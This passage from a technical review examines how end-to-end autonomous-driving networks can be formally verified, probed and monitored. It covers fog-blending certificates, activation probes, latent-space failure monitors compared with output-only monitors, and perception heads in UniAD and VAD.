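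A revised version of the paper adds a task in which a car brakes for a stopped vehicle. On all four tasks, the generated images were closer to the originals than those from a generator with random inputs, and the computed sets were 2 to 637 times smaller. But on the braking task, the verifier had produced no result for 56% of the starting conditions after 800 seconds. The revised version leaves the connection with the original system to future work, so its certificates hold only for the model. In both versions, the original images come from a simulator rather than a camera on a road.

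Another weakness of a generator with one image per state is that the proof covers only one version of each scene, while real images of the same scene differ with light and weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) aims to correct this with a generator that takes a few additional inputs, each standing for a physical quantity with a stated range. The proof covers every combination of values within those ranges.

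Their main example is a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle, with images of 32 by 32 pixels from a driving simulator. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to settle each one. They also ran their verifier on the older generator from the 2024 paper:

| Camera model and method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
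|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older greyscale generator, 2024 method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Older greyscale generator, 2026 method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour generator, 2026 method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The second row is an advance because it leaves no starting condition undecided. The verifier had as yet analysed very few of the 1,825 cells in the last row, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

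One part of the braking system estimates the distance to the obstacle from the image, and another chooses the braking force from that estimate and the car's speed. An engineer could therefore set a separate limit on the distance error. The amount of computation needed for the proof also depended heavily on the choice of distance estimator. In about 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with a simple convolutional estimator, but only 10 with the larger one from the original benchmark, which uses attention, as many modern networks do. But the larger estimator was more accurate, with an average error of 17 centimetres instead of 38.

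Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formally guarantees their generator matches a real camera. Every learned camera model has this gap. If the generator draws an obstacle half a metre too far to the left, a proof about the generated images gives little assurance about the real scene.

### Blending clear and foggy images

Ghalan and colleagues avoided a general camera model. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to render the same view twice from each of many positions along a road. One image shows the road in clear conditions, and the other shows it in fog, at night or under a low sun. They then defined a family of images between the two:

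x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

At s = 0 the network receives the clear image, and at s = 1 it receives the fully fogged image. The verification problem has one unknown number instead of thousands of unknown pixels, and CROWN can bound the steering for every value of s.

The team had first tried a standard formula for fog. Its images matched the simulator's fog fairly well, but the network reacted to them much more strongly than to the simulator's images, so the team abandoned the formula. Any method that generates images could have the same problem, because an image can look right and still make the network steer differently.

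The team trained two networks for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. For each road, one network was trained only on clear images and the other on images from all four conditions. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. They controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held the car at 20 miles per hour. Because larger networks take more computation to verify, the team trained each network to imitate a larger, unverified one.

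### From lane width to a steering tolerance

The next step was to decide how large a change in steering to allow when fog is added. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, including its mirrors. A centred car therefore has (3.5 − 2.164) ÷ 2 = 0.668 metres to spare on each side.

If the steering angle is wrong by a constant amount Δδ, the car's heading drifts steadily, and its sideways offset grows with the square of the time T:

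offset = v² T² Δδ ÷ (2L)

The speed v is 8.94 metres per second, and the distance between the axles, L, is 3.005 metres. The team set T to 1.85 seconds. An offset of 0.668 metres then corresponds to a steering error of 0.84 degrees. The network expresses steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the tolerance is 0.84 ÷ 70 = 0.0120.

At each position, the verifier computes how far the steering on a blended image can differ from the same network's steering on the clear image. The team averaged these differences over the route and certified a network if the average could not exceed 0.0120 in either direction. It used an average because an error to the left and a later one to the right largely cancel out. An earlier version, which used the worst single image, rejected networks that drove well.

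On the arterial road, the calculation covers 133 positions, each with its own strength of fog. Ghalan and colleagues note that trying ten strengths at each position would require 10¹³³ combinations, whereas the bound takes a few minutes on one GPU. The comparison is correct but overstates the difficulty, because the steering at each position depends only on the fog there. The worst combination is therefore the worst strength at each position. With the range of s cut into 16 pieces, the verifier needs 133 × 16 = 2,128 small calculations. Cutting the range this finely matters because with only four pieces, one of the bounds was 1.07 times the tolerance.

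### Driven and certified cases

The team also drove three laps in each condition. The table shows the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, converted to metres, and whether the verifier certified the network. A certificate for clear weather would be trivial, because the calculation compares the clear image with itself.

| Road and training images | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
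| Highway, clear only | 0.28 | 0.40, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all four conditions | 0.12 | 0.11, certified | 0.26, certified | 0.16, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | 0.42 | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all four conditions | 0.40 | 0.59, not certified | 0.30, not certified | 0.67, certified |

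The certificate agrees with the drive in 10 of the 12 cases that involve fog, night or low sun. All six highway cases agree, but the team had chosen the value of 1.85 seconds based on when cars left their lane on that highway. The arterial road is the fairer test because the team reused the value there unchanged, and four of its six cases agree.

The number of seconds matters because the tolerance depends on its square. Ghalan and colleagues report that every highway result holds for a wide range of values, including the 1.5 seconds that drivers typically need to react to a surprise. They do not report the same for the arterial road, where some results are much closer to the limit.

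### Failures at intermediate strengths

The arterial network trained only on clear images had a larger average steering error at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun than at full strength. In fog, the error was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength but reached 1.01 times at s = 0.41. Under low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength but reached 1.87 times at s = 0.60. A verifier that checked only full strength would have certified both cases.

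This is good evidence that checking only the end points can miss the worst case. Ghalan and colleagues also use the intermediate strengths to explain why the car left its lane on every lap in these conditions. That explanation doesn't work, because the conditions were at full strength on those laps, and the calculated error at full strength was within the tolerance. The verifier rejected the right networks, but because of images that the car's camera never captured on those laps. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, and the team lists such tests as future work.

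Averaging over the route may account for some of the mismatch. Suppose the steering error is ten times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions, about 14 metres apart, and zero at the other 131. The car leaves its lane if nothing corrects it, but the average error is only 0.15 times the tolerance. The fog result is also close to the limit. If the team had set T to 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85, the error at s = 0.41 would have been within the tolerance.

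It is also unclear whether the intermediate images could occur. In real fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance. Fog of half the density therefore resembles a blend with s near 0.5 for the road just ahead but close to 1 for distant objects, so no single value of s fits the whole image. The blend between day and night is even less realistic, because the simulator switches on the headlights after dark and the intermediate images show them partly on in partial daylight.

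### Two clean drives without a certificate

The arterial network trained on all four conditions kept its lane in fog and at night, but the verifier certified neither case. Even a tighter bound would not have changed this, because the team found combinations of strengths, different at each position, for which the average error reaches 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times at night. With the same strength along the whole road, as in the test drives, the error stayed within the tolerance.

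The proof therefore covers more conditions than the drives do. Fog can be patchy, so it is reasonable to vary its density along the road. But the worst combination requires the fog at each of the 133 positions to have exactly the density that pushes the steering furthest in the same direction. A developer might reasonably accept a network that fails only in that case. With T at 1.5 seconds, both combinations would fall within the tolerance.

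In fog, the refusal may still point to a real weakness. The car strayed as far as 0.59 metres from the centre, close to its limit of 0.668 metres. When the team trained 16 more networks for this road, none passed a stricter driving test, and every network that reached the fog laps failed there. At night the car stayed within 0.30 metres of the centre, so the drives don't suggest a similar weakness.

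### Deviation from the network's own steering

The certificate limits how far fog can move the steering away from what the same network does in clear weather, but it does not guarantee that the steering suits the road. A network that always steered straight ahead would earn a certificate for every condition because its steering would never change, even though it would drive off the road at a bend. Ghalan and colleagues therefore first require each network to drive well in clear conditions, which they establish by testing rather than proof.

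For example, in the low-sun case (last row of the table), the verifier certified the network, but on the road the car used its entire margin of 0.67 metres. The car had already strayed 0.40 metres from the centre in clear weather, and the tolerance allows the low sun to add another 0.668 metres. Subtracting the clear-weather error first would give a stricter tolerance of about 0.27 metres for the disturbance.

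The proofs also cover only a small part of what current driving models do. Guan and colleagues describe direct regression from sensors to control as the narrowest form of end-to-end driving, and many newer models plan whole trajectories instead. The bounds also take more computation for larger networks and networks with attention, as the braking example showed.

Requirements about other road users are harder to express in this way than requirements about weather. A developer could render the crossing once empty and once with a pedestrian on it, but the images in between would show a half-transparent person, and there is no rule for how a car should respond to one.

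## Can checkable facts be read from inside the network?

A network that outputs only a steering angle still has to respond differently to right and left bends, so the two must produce different *activations* in its inner layers. Activations are the numbers that neurons output for a given image. If a small classifier, called a *probe*, can read "the road bends right" from these numbers, engineers can again write requirements that refer to the bend, without changing the network.

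### Examples in place of a definition

Cheng and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind in 2019. Because nobody can define a strong right-hand bend in terms of pixels, the team used images that people had labelled instead. Their method needs four things:

- **f(x)**, the activations of one layer close to the output, for an image x.
- **t**, the few layers after it, which turn those activations into the network's output. The output for image x is therefore t(f(x)).
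- **h**, a classifier that reads the same activations and outputs 1 for a strong right-hand bend and 0 otherwise. Developers train it until it classifies every labelled training image correctly.
- **A set of forbidden outputs**, described by linear inequalities, such as steering below −c (strongly to the left).

The network is safe in this respect if no image of a strong right-hand bend produces a forbidden output. Cheng and colleagues reduce this to a statement about the last layers alone:

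*If no list of activations n has both h(n) = 1 and a forbidden output t(n), the network is safe.*

To prove this, suppose the network were unsafe, so that some image x showed a right-hand bend and produced a forbidden output. Let n = f(x) be the network's activations for x. Then t(n) is forbidden, because it is the network's output for x, and h(n) = 1, because x shows a right-hand bend. This contradicts the premise that no such n exists.

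The step to h(n) = 1 assumes that the classifier is right about every possible image, including those outside its training set. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, which they call "perfect generalization". Making it means the verifier doesn't have to analyze pixels or the many layers that process them.

### The region that training images occupy

As stated, the result requires a search over every possible list of activations, including many that no image produces. Suppose a layer has two neurons, a and b, where a is high for right-hand bends and b is high for left-hand bends. The steering output is a − b, with negative values meaning left, and steering of −0.5 or below is forbidden. The classifier outputs 1 when a − 0.5b is at least 0.3. With a = 1.1 and b = 1.6, the classifier outputs 1 and the steering is −0.5, so the proof fails even if no image produces those activations.

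Suppose neither neuron ever exceeded 0.9 on the training images. Together, the two conditions require b to be at least 1.6, so no violation exists within the training range.

Cheng and colleagues use this idea to get a proof. They run the training images through the network, record the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and search only the region within those limits. This region is often too large because, as in the earlier fog example, the limits don't capture how the values of different neurons are related. To shrink it, they sometimes also record the smallest and largest difference between the values of neighbouring neurons.

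The proof now holds only while the activations stay inside the region, so a runtime monitor compares them with the recorded limits as the car drives and raises a warning when they fall outside. This is assume-guarantee reasoning within a single network. Cheng and colleagues consider the monitor worthwhile even without a proof, because unusual activations can reveal a gap in the training data or a car outside its operational design domain. However, an unfamiliar scene can produce activations within all the limits, and the monitor would then not raise a warning.

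The region, the classifier and the proof are all specific to one set of weights, so developers have to produce all three again after retraining. This is the instability Salay and colleagues objected to.

### Bends that the classifier misses

No real classifier generalizes perfectly, so let γ be the probability that an image shows a strong right-hand bend and the classifier outputs 0. The proof does not cover such images, so Cheng and colleagues claim the property only with probability 1 − γ.

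This figure can look better than it is, because γ is a share of all images, not just those that show bends. Suppose that 2% of images show a strong right-hand bend and the classifier misses one in ten of them. Then γ is 0.2% and the guarantee has a probability of 99.8%, but the proof does not cover a tenth of the bends. An engineer should ask for the miss rate among bends instead. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 independent images of bends with no misses.

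The misses are also likely to be harmful, because the classifier reads the same activations that determine the steering. Suppose a pattern of shadows on a bend gives the late layer the values it normally has on a straight road. The network then steers straight ahead and the car leaves the road, but the classifier outputs 0, so the proof excludes the image. The method can therefore prove that the last layers respond acceptably to a bend that the earlier layers have registered, but not that the earlier layers register every bend, as a perception requirement would demand.

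### The Audi results

The team applied the method to a network from Audi that computes the next point for the car to drive to and the direction it should face there, as a standby for a conventional system. The images came from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany and varied in weather and in the car's lane. The late layers contained only ReLU neurons and a simple rescaling step, so an exact solver could search the region without the overestimates that bound propagation produces.

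The solver proved that, as long as the monitor raises no warning, the network can't suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right. It could not prove that the network never suggests going straight ahead there. The two-neuron example behaves the same way, since a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 satisfy the classifier and give a steering output of only 0.1. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the network itself was the main reason the second proof failed. The unproved property matters more in practice, because going straight at a bend also takes the car out of its lane and is a more likely failure than swerving the wrong way.

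The method failed at the first step for traffic in adjacent lanes, because a classifier reading the late layers could detect another vehicle there barely better than chance. The team explains this with information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network reducing a large image to a few numbers discards information unrelated to those numbers along the way. This network is trained only to produce a good waypoint. If the best waypoint in the car's own lane is the same with or without a lorry alongside, training does nothing to preserve information about the lorry in the late layers.

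A requirement such as "never move left when a vehicle is alongside" therefore has nothing to refer to in those layers. An earlier layer may still contain information about the lorry, but the verifier would then have to analyse more of the network. If the information is gone, the output cannot depend on it, which is acceptable for a network that only follows its lane but alarming for one that also changes lanes. However, a classifier's failure to find the information is weak evidence that it is gone, because a better classifier might have found it.

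Labelling examples of every condition also takes a lot of work. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoided this by using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. They fitted a linear map from an image classifier's activations to CLIP's, so that the strength of a concept such as "wheels" became a quantity a solver can handle. One requirement was that any image the classifier labels "truck" should match "wheels" more strongly than "ears".

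The solver checked each requirement in seconds, but the requirements held only in small regions of activations. All of them held in three regions, each containing just one valid input. Mangal and colleagues describe defining a realistic set of inputs as an open problem.

### What a successful reading establishes

Suppose that a probe does work, and reports "pedestrian on the left" correctly on new images. Engineers might draw any of three conclusions from this, and each needs its own evidence:

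| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is decodable | A probe recovers it from the activations on new data | Using the fact as the condition in a requirement |
| The driving model uses the fact | Changing the fact changes the plan in an appropriate way | Treating the reading as a reason for what the car does |
| The reading adds information | A monitor that receives the activations does better than one that receives only the car's motion, route command and plan | Building a monitor that needs access to the network |

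A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the claim in the top row, because a network's activations can encode a fact that has no effect on the network's output.

### Probing for where other vehicles will go

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts about other vehicles can be decoded from driving models and whether the models use them. One of their three models learned by imitating recorded driving, another learned by trial and error in a simulator, and the third predicts the trajectories of many vehicles at once. All three take a list of vehicles and a map as input instead of camera images, which gives them every vehicle's current position. The probes tested whether the models also compute where those vehicles will go.

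The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide. They trained a linear probe to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The probe computes one weighted sum of the network's activations for each square and picks the square with the highest sum. They also trained an identical probe on the raw input, because without that comparison a good score might show only that a vehicle's future position is easy to work out from its present one.

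The activations gave better predictions than the raw input in nearly every case, so the models had computed something useful, but the predictions were still poor. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. For the imitation model, the score for other vehicles stayed below 10%, while the score for the car's own future position exceeded 50%. Averaging over all squares lowers both scores because it gives a rarely occupied square as much weight as one that is often occupied. The car's own future position is also easier to read because the model's output determines it.

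In the imitation model, early layers yielded slightly more information about other vehicles than late layers did. Late layers yielded more than early ones about the car's own position one second ahead, once the training set was large. The differences are at most about two percentage points, but they fit the explanation for the Audi network, that layers closer to the output carry less information about other traffic.

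Jeon and colleagues also examined the moments before simulated collisions. In the imitation model, the probe's signal for the area close to the car was weak and diffuse until the last second before the collision, when it rose sharply. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second, but the car in the crossing example needs about 23 metres to respond and stop. A requirement on a decoded fact would therefore need to include a deadline, as the range requirement on an object list does.

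### Changing a prediction inside the network

To find out whether the models use these predictions, Jeon and colleagues altered them in the middle of the computation. A linear probe has a set of weights w for each square, and adding those weights to a vehicle's activations g makes the probe more likely to name that square:

g′ = g + α · w

α sets the strength of the change, and the researchers averaged w over the time steps they wanted to alter. They applied the change to one vehicle in an early layer, let the rest of the network run, and used a probe on a late layer to read the car's own plan. In some scenes they changed a vehicle's predicted path, for instance so that it overlapped with the car's, and checked whether the car reacted suitably. In others they corrected a wrong prediction and checked whether the plan improved.

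| Model | Changed prediction: plan adapted | Corrected prediction: plan improved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Trial and error | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| Trajectory prediction | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The plan responded as intended in about three-fifths of the scenes, which is evidence that the models use their predictions some of the time. The imitation model slowed down or changed its route, the responses that matter most for safety, in 24 of the 28 scenes that called for this, but it sped up in only 4 of the 15 scenes where it should have.

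These counts have two weaknesses. The researchers read the new plan with a probe and did not let the altered network drive, so it is unclear whether the car would have moved differently. They also show some scenes in which they pushed a prediction towards a random square, but don't count how often this changed the plan. If almost any disturbance shifts the plan, some of the successes could be accidental. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), which probes models that turn images and text into motion, has a stricter design. Each of its causal tests includes a push in a random direction, to measure the effect of an arbitrary disturbance, and a positive control, to confirm that the test can detect an effect.

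A model can also use a fact in a way that no engineer would specify. When Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles from the simulation, the car left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, although an empty road should be easier to drive on. They attribute this to training data in which a car is rarely alone. A probe for nearby vehicles would have correctly shown that there were none, even though their absence made the car drive worse.

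### Removing a pedestrian from the picture

Engineers can also test from the outside whether a model uses a fact, by changing the scene. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, took real camera frames with a pedestrian near the car's path and digitally erased the pedestrian. They compared the plans that six published driving models produced with and without the pedestrian. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original frame and in only 8.5% of the edited ones. They also darkened a copy of each original frame to imitate night, and the detector still found the pedestrian in about 90% of these.

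The main test used 246 scenes from Singapore. In most of them the recorded car was standing still, so the researchers also gave the models false speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. This produced 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian actually walked. The researchers counted a response as avoidance if adding the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and left at least half a metre more distance between the car and the pedestrian. Only 15 of the 787 cases, or 1.9%, met both conditions.

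On a separate set of frames, erasing the pedestrian moved the plans of all six models only 23% to 47% as far as darkening the scene did. Lighting is somewhat relevant, since a careful driver might slow down in the dark, but three of the models planned to go faster.

In these open-loop tests, each plan covered 2.5 seconds from a single recorded moment, so a model that failed to react might still have braked shortly afterwards. Pairing a false speed with images from a stationary car also creates a situation that no model meets on the road. Using only the recorded speeds, the team found avoidance in one of 53 cases, a similar rate but from a small sample. The result is therefore strong evidence that these plans seldom depended on the pedestrian in this set-up, but weaker evidence about how the models would drive.

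Yang and colleagues did not probe the models' activations, so the pedestrian may well have been decodable in some of them. The main danger in relying on probes is that a pedestrian can be decodable without affecting the plan. A developer could show that a probe finds 99.99% of pedestrians at 27 metres, as the perception requirement for the crossing specifies, even though the model doesn't use that information in planning.

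### A probe that warns of failures

A probe can also predict whether the driving model is about to fail, which might be useful even if nobody can say what facts the prediction rests on. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built such a monitor for UniAD, VAD and a third model called DriveTransformer. All three keep separate groups of internal vectors for other road users, the car itself and the map. The method, the Structured Representation Probe, has these steps:

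1. Let the driving model drive 220 simulated routes, and record every collision, red-light or stop-sign violation and departure from the route.
2. Label each moment according to whether such a failure follows within two seconds.
3. Learn one set of weights for each group of vectors, so that every vector gets a risk score ℓ.
4. Combine the N scores into one: g = ln((e^ℓ₁ + … + e^ℓN) ÷ N).
5. Issue a warning when g exceeds a threshold.

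The formula in step 4 gives a result between the average and the maximum. For scores of 0, 0, 0 and 4, the average is 1 and the formula gives 2.7. One dangerous road user in a crowd therefore still raises the score noticeably, but a large number of harmless ones doesn't. The driving model stays unchanged, and computing the score adds at most 2.7% to its running time.

Liang and colleagues trained the probe on 132 of the routes, used 44 to choose settings and tested it on the other 44. They compared it with three existing kinds of monitor. Of those three, the one with the highest AUROC looks for sudden changes in the car's recent plans and controls.

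AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment before a failure than to a randomly chosen ordinary moment. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are, a monitor with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If one moment in 1,000 precedes a failure, a monitor that flags half of those moments and 5% of the others raises about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

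| Driving model | AUROC: probe | AUROC: plan changes | Failures with a warning: probe | Failures with a warning: plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 50% | 51% |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 73% | 57% |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 71% | 72% |

The last two columns show results with false alarms allowed in 5% of ordinary moments, or three minutes in every hour of trouble-free driving. At that setting, the probe warned of clearly more failures than the simpler monitor only for UniAD, but the probe's warnings came earlier on average for all three models. When the probe did warn, its first warning came about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds before the failure. A car at 50 km/h covers 20 to 24 metres in that time, so many of these warnings would come just early enough, or just too late, for it to stop.

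The probe also worked on 220 new simulated routes, with AUROC values between 0.807 and 0.923. On these routes, the researchers deleted one group of DriveTransformer's vectors at a time. Deleting the vectors for the car itself reduced the share of failures with a warning from 68% to 41%. Deleting those for other road users reduced it only to 63%, and deleting those for the map only to 67%. The warnings therefore depended mainly on the car's own state and intentions, much of which a monitor could get from the speedometer and the planned trajectory. Liang and colleagues did not compare the probe with a classifier trained on those two sources and the same record of failures, so the probe's advantage may come from being trained on failures and not from access to the network.

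### Comparing the probe with the plan

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) made that kind of comparison for VAD, using recorded drives. One monitor received the 512 numbers that VAD computes internally for planning. Another received 24 numbers available outside the network: the car's motion, the route command and the six points of the planned trajectory. A third received both sets. All three were small neural networks, trained the same way and tested on scenes not used in training.

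They mainly defined failure as a plan that differed from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average over three seconds. The monitor with internal access reached an AUROC of 0.868, lower than the 0.924 of the monitor without it. Combining the two sets of numbers gave 0.917, so the internal ones added nothing measurable.

The comparison might be unfair, because this definition of failure is calculated from the planned trajectory. A monitor that receives the trajectory already has one of the two paths in the calculation and only has to guess the other. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that depend on things absent from the 24 numbers, namely the true positions of other road users and the edges of the road:

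| Definition of failure | Internal numbers | Motion, command and plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan more than 2 m from the human driver's path | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Plan touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Plan passes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | No clear gain |

Circularity therefore doesn't explain the result. The two monitors were equally mediocre in the last row, where internal information about other road users should help most. One plausible reason is that a planner usually avoids the road users it has registered, so the remaining close passes involve those it has missed or misjudged, and a probe can't read a pedestrian the network failed to register.

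Advani and colleagues also found that a high AUROC can have a trivial cause. When they defined failure as a final heading more than 10 degrees from the human driver's, the internal numbers gave an AUROC of 0.910. But the route command alone gave 0.795, because such errors are much more common in turns than on straight roads. The monitors had mostly learned to recognise turns, and on strongly curved paths every monitor was close to chance at detecting failures.

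The pattern was similar for LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the lanes from camera images. A monitor that received only the finished map predicted large errors with an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.780 for one that read the internal layers. Tests of two networks with a few small classifiers can't establish that internal access never helps, and a more elaborate monitor might extract more from the internal layers. Both tests used recorded data, while Liang and colleagues read more of the models' internal vectors and let the models drive in simulation. Still, anyone who proposes an internal monitor now has to show that it outperforms one that receives only the outputs.

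Even a failure monitor that passed this test could not replace a perception requirement. The requirement for the crossing is detection at 27 metres, and a risk score of 0.8 does not give a distance to check against it. A probe trained on pedestrian positions could give a distance, but developers would have to label the scenes and then use interventions or edited images to show that the plan depends on what the probe reads. Jeon and colleagues probed three models that received positions as input, and the two monitoring studies predicted failures, so none of these studies tested such a probe on a model that drives from camera images.

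## Does it help if the network also reports the objects and lanes it sees?

Developers who label pedestrians to train a probe can also use those labels to train the driving model itself. They add an *output head*, a few layers that turn the network's internal numbers into a list of objects or a map of the lanes, and penalise the network whenever the list or map is wrong. Unlike a probe, an output head changes the driving model, because training on the head's errors also adjusts the layers that process the images. In the Audi network, the late layers held almost no readable information about vehicles alongside. Training with a head for those vehicles would have penalised the network for losing that information, at least in the layers that feed the head.

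The penalties for bad perception and bad driving go into one sum. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VAD*, use six terms:

L = ω₁·L_map + ω₂·L_motion + ω₃·L_collision + ω₄·L_boundary + ω₅·L_direction + ω₆·L_imitation

L_imitation measures how far the planned path is from the human driver's. L_map and L_motion compare the reported lanes and road users with the labels, and the other three terms compare the plan with the network's own report. The weights ω set how much each kind of error counts, so raising ω₁ favours a better map but may make the plan worse. Labelling takes a lot of work. nuScenes, the public dataset used for both VAD and UniAD, has 1.4 million labelled boxes for about five and a half hours of driving.

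### What passes between the modules

UniAD's developers, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), describe its design in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. Information about the pedestrian at the crossing would take this route through it:

1. An encoder combines the camera images into a grid seen from above, in which each cell holds learned numbers about one patch of ground.
2. The tracking module reads the grid and keeps one learned vector for each road user. A head turns the pedestrian's vector into a box with a class and a position.
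3. The mapping module does the same for lanes, dividers and crossings.
4. The motion module takes both sets of vectors and the grid, and forecasts where everyone will go. The car itself has a vector too.
5. The occupancy module predicts which patches of ground each road user will cover.
6. The planner combines the car's vector with the route command, reads the grid again and outputs a path.

Later modules receive the pedestrian's vector and estimated position, but not the finished box. UniAD uses the occupancy map more directly. After the planner produces a path, an optimiser shifts it away from patches marked as occupied while keeping it close to the original. In one comparison, this correction reduced the collision rate over three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%. It also increased the path's distance from the human driver's path after one second from 0.44 to 0.54 metres.

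VAD has no occupancy map and no such correction. Its planner reads the vectors for road users and lanes, and their estimated positions, and condenses them into the 512 numbers that Advani and colleagues audited. VAD instead uses a training penalty called L_collision. The plan should stay at least 1.5 metres to the side of any reported road user and 3 metres ahead or behind, and the penalty is the shortfall. A plan that leaves only 2 metres to someone ahead adds a penalty of 1. This pushes the plan and the report to agree during training, but nothing in VAD compares the two once the car is on the road.

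### What perception training does for the plan

Hu and colleagues trained UniAD with different sets of modules and scored the plans on recorded drives:

| Version of UniAD | Average distance from the human's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Separate heads for every task on shared features | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion modules feed the planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
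| All modules, including occupancy | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The version with separate heads produced slightly worse plans than the planner alone. Plans improved when the planner could use what the other modules had computed. Most of the drop in collisions came with the occupancy module, though some of it may be due to the correction rather than better learning.

In VAD, removing the road users' vectors from the planner's input raised the collision rate only from 0.22% to 0.26%. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the planner needs them, but the increase is surprisingly small for a planner that no longer receives direct information about other road users. A likely reason is that the test was open loop, where continuing as before is usually close to what the human did. When the researchers gave VAD the car's own current motion, its average distance from the human's path fell from 0.72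 to 0.37 metres, a larger change than in any of the perception experiments. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) questions nuScenes planning scores for this reason. *MAP* (2025) likewise found that removing some modules from a baseline model barely affected its plans, although the slimmed-down model that followed had a relatively poor collision rate. These experiments show that perception modules help a model imitate recorded drives, but are weaker evidence that the modules help it avoid people.

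### Models trained without perception labels

Labels are expensive, so some researchers have tried to do without them. *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (2024) identified poor scene representation as the common weakness of such models and tried to correct it by training the network to predict the future. *World4Drive* (2025) predicts an internal representation of the scene that would follow each of several possible trajectories. Training then compares these predictions with what the cameras recorded next, instead of with labels.

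Recent results mostly come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans on recorded sensor data. Its score, PDMS, is out of 100 and multiplies pass/fail terms, such as staying on the road, by an average of graded terms, such as progress. *ReDrive* (2026), which uses only cameras and has no perception modules, scored 91.0, more than several models that have them. *DriveZero* (2026), also camera-only, scored 94.8, the same as the human driver. Its training still used object descriptions, because its teacher was a planner that received the true state of each scene in symbolic form.

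When researchers trained the same model with and without extra tasks, the scores differed little. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports that the planner TransFuser scored 83.6 points with perception labels and 82.6 without, on a newer version of the score. In *NativeDrive* (2026), the best extra visual task added 0.41 points on average over three training runs. Better perception also doesn't always lead to better plans. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) compared versions of a small VAD model. The version that planned best scored lower on mapping and on several measures of motion forecasting than two versions that planned worse.

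A high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that a model handles pedestrians well, though. Yang and colleagues scored six models on 783 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore, and the model with the best overall score came fifth on the 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. So a model that scores well without perception labels may still need them to drive safely. The better argument for an object head is that engineers can check its output, but the usefulness of that check depends on how the output relates to the plan.

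### Bottleneck outputs and side outputs

A *bottleneck output* is the planner's only source of information about the scene. Autoware's perception messages together form one. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) shows the danger of such an output in Apollo, another open-source modular stack. In a simulated test, Apollo detected a pedestrian, lost them for a few frames and planned a new trajectory as if nobody were there. It detected them again too late to prevent a collision. The planner had no other source of information about the pedestrian, so the fault is easy to find in the list of detected objects, where the pedestrian disappears just before the plan changes.

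A *side output* is anything the network produces alongside the plan that the plan need not depend on. The boxes in UniAD and VAD are mostly side outputs, and so is any explanation that a model writes in words.

Suppose a network's internal vector for a pedestrian has two numbers, u and v. The object head lists a pedestrian when u is above 0.5, and the planner brakes when v is above 0.5. Pedestrians in the training data nearly always produced high values of both. The car approaches a crossing at 50 km/h, and 30 metres ahead someone in the road is bending down to pick up a bag, producing u = 0.9 and v = 0.2. The head lists a pedestrian in the right place, but the plan takes the car through that place without slowing, and testing only the list would not reveal the fault.

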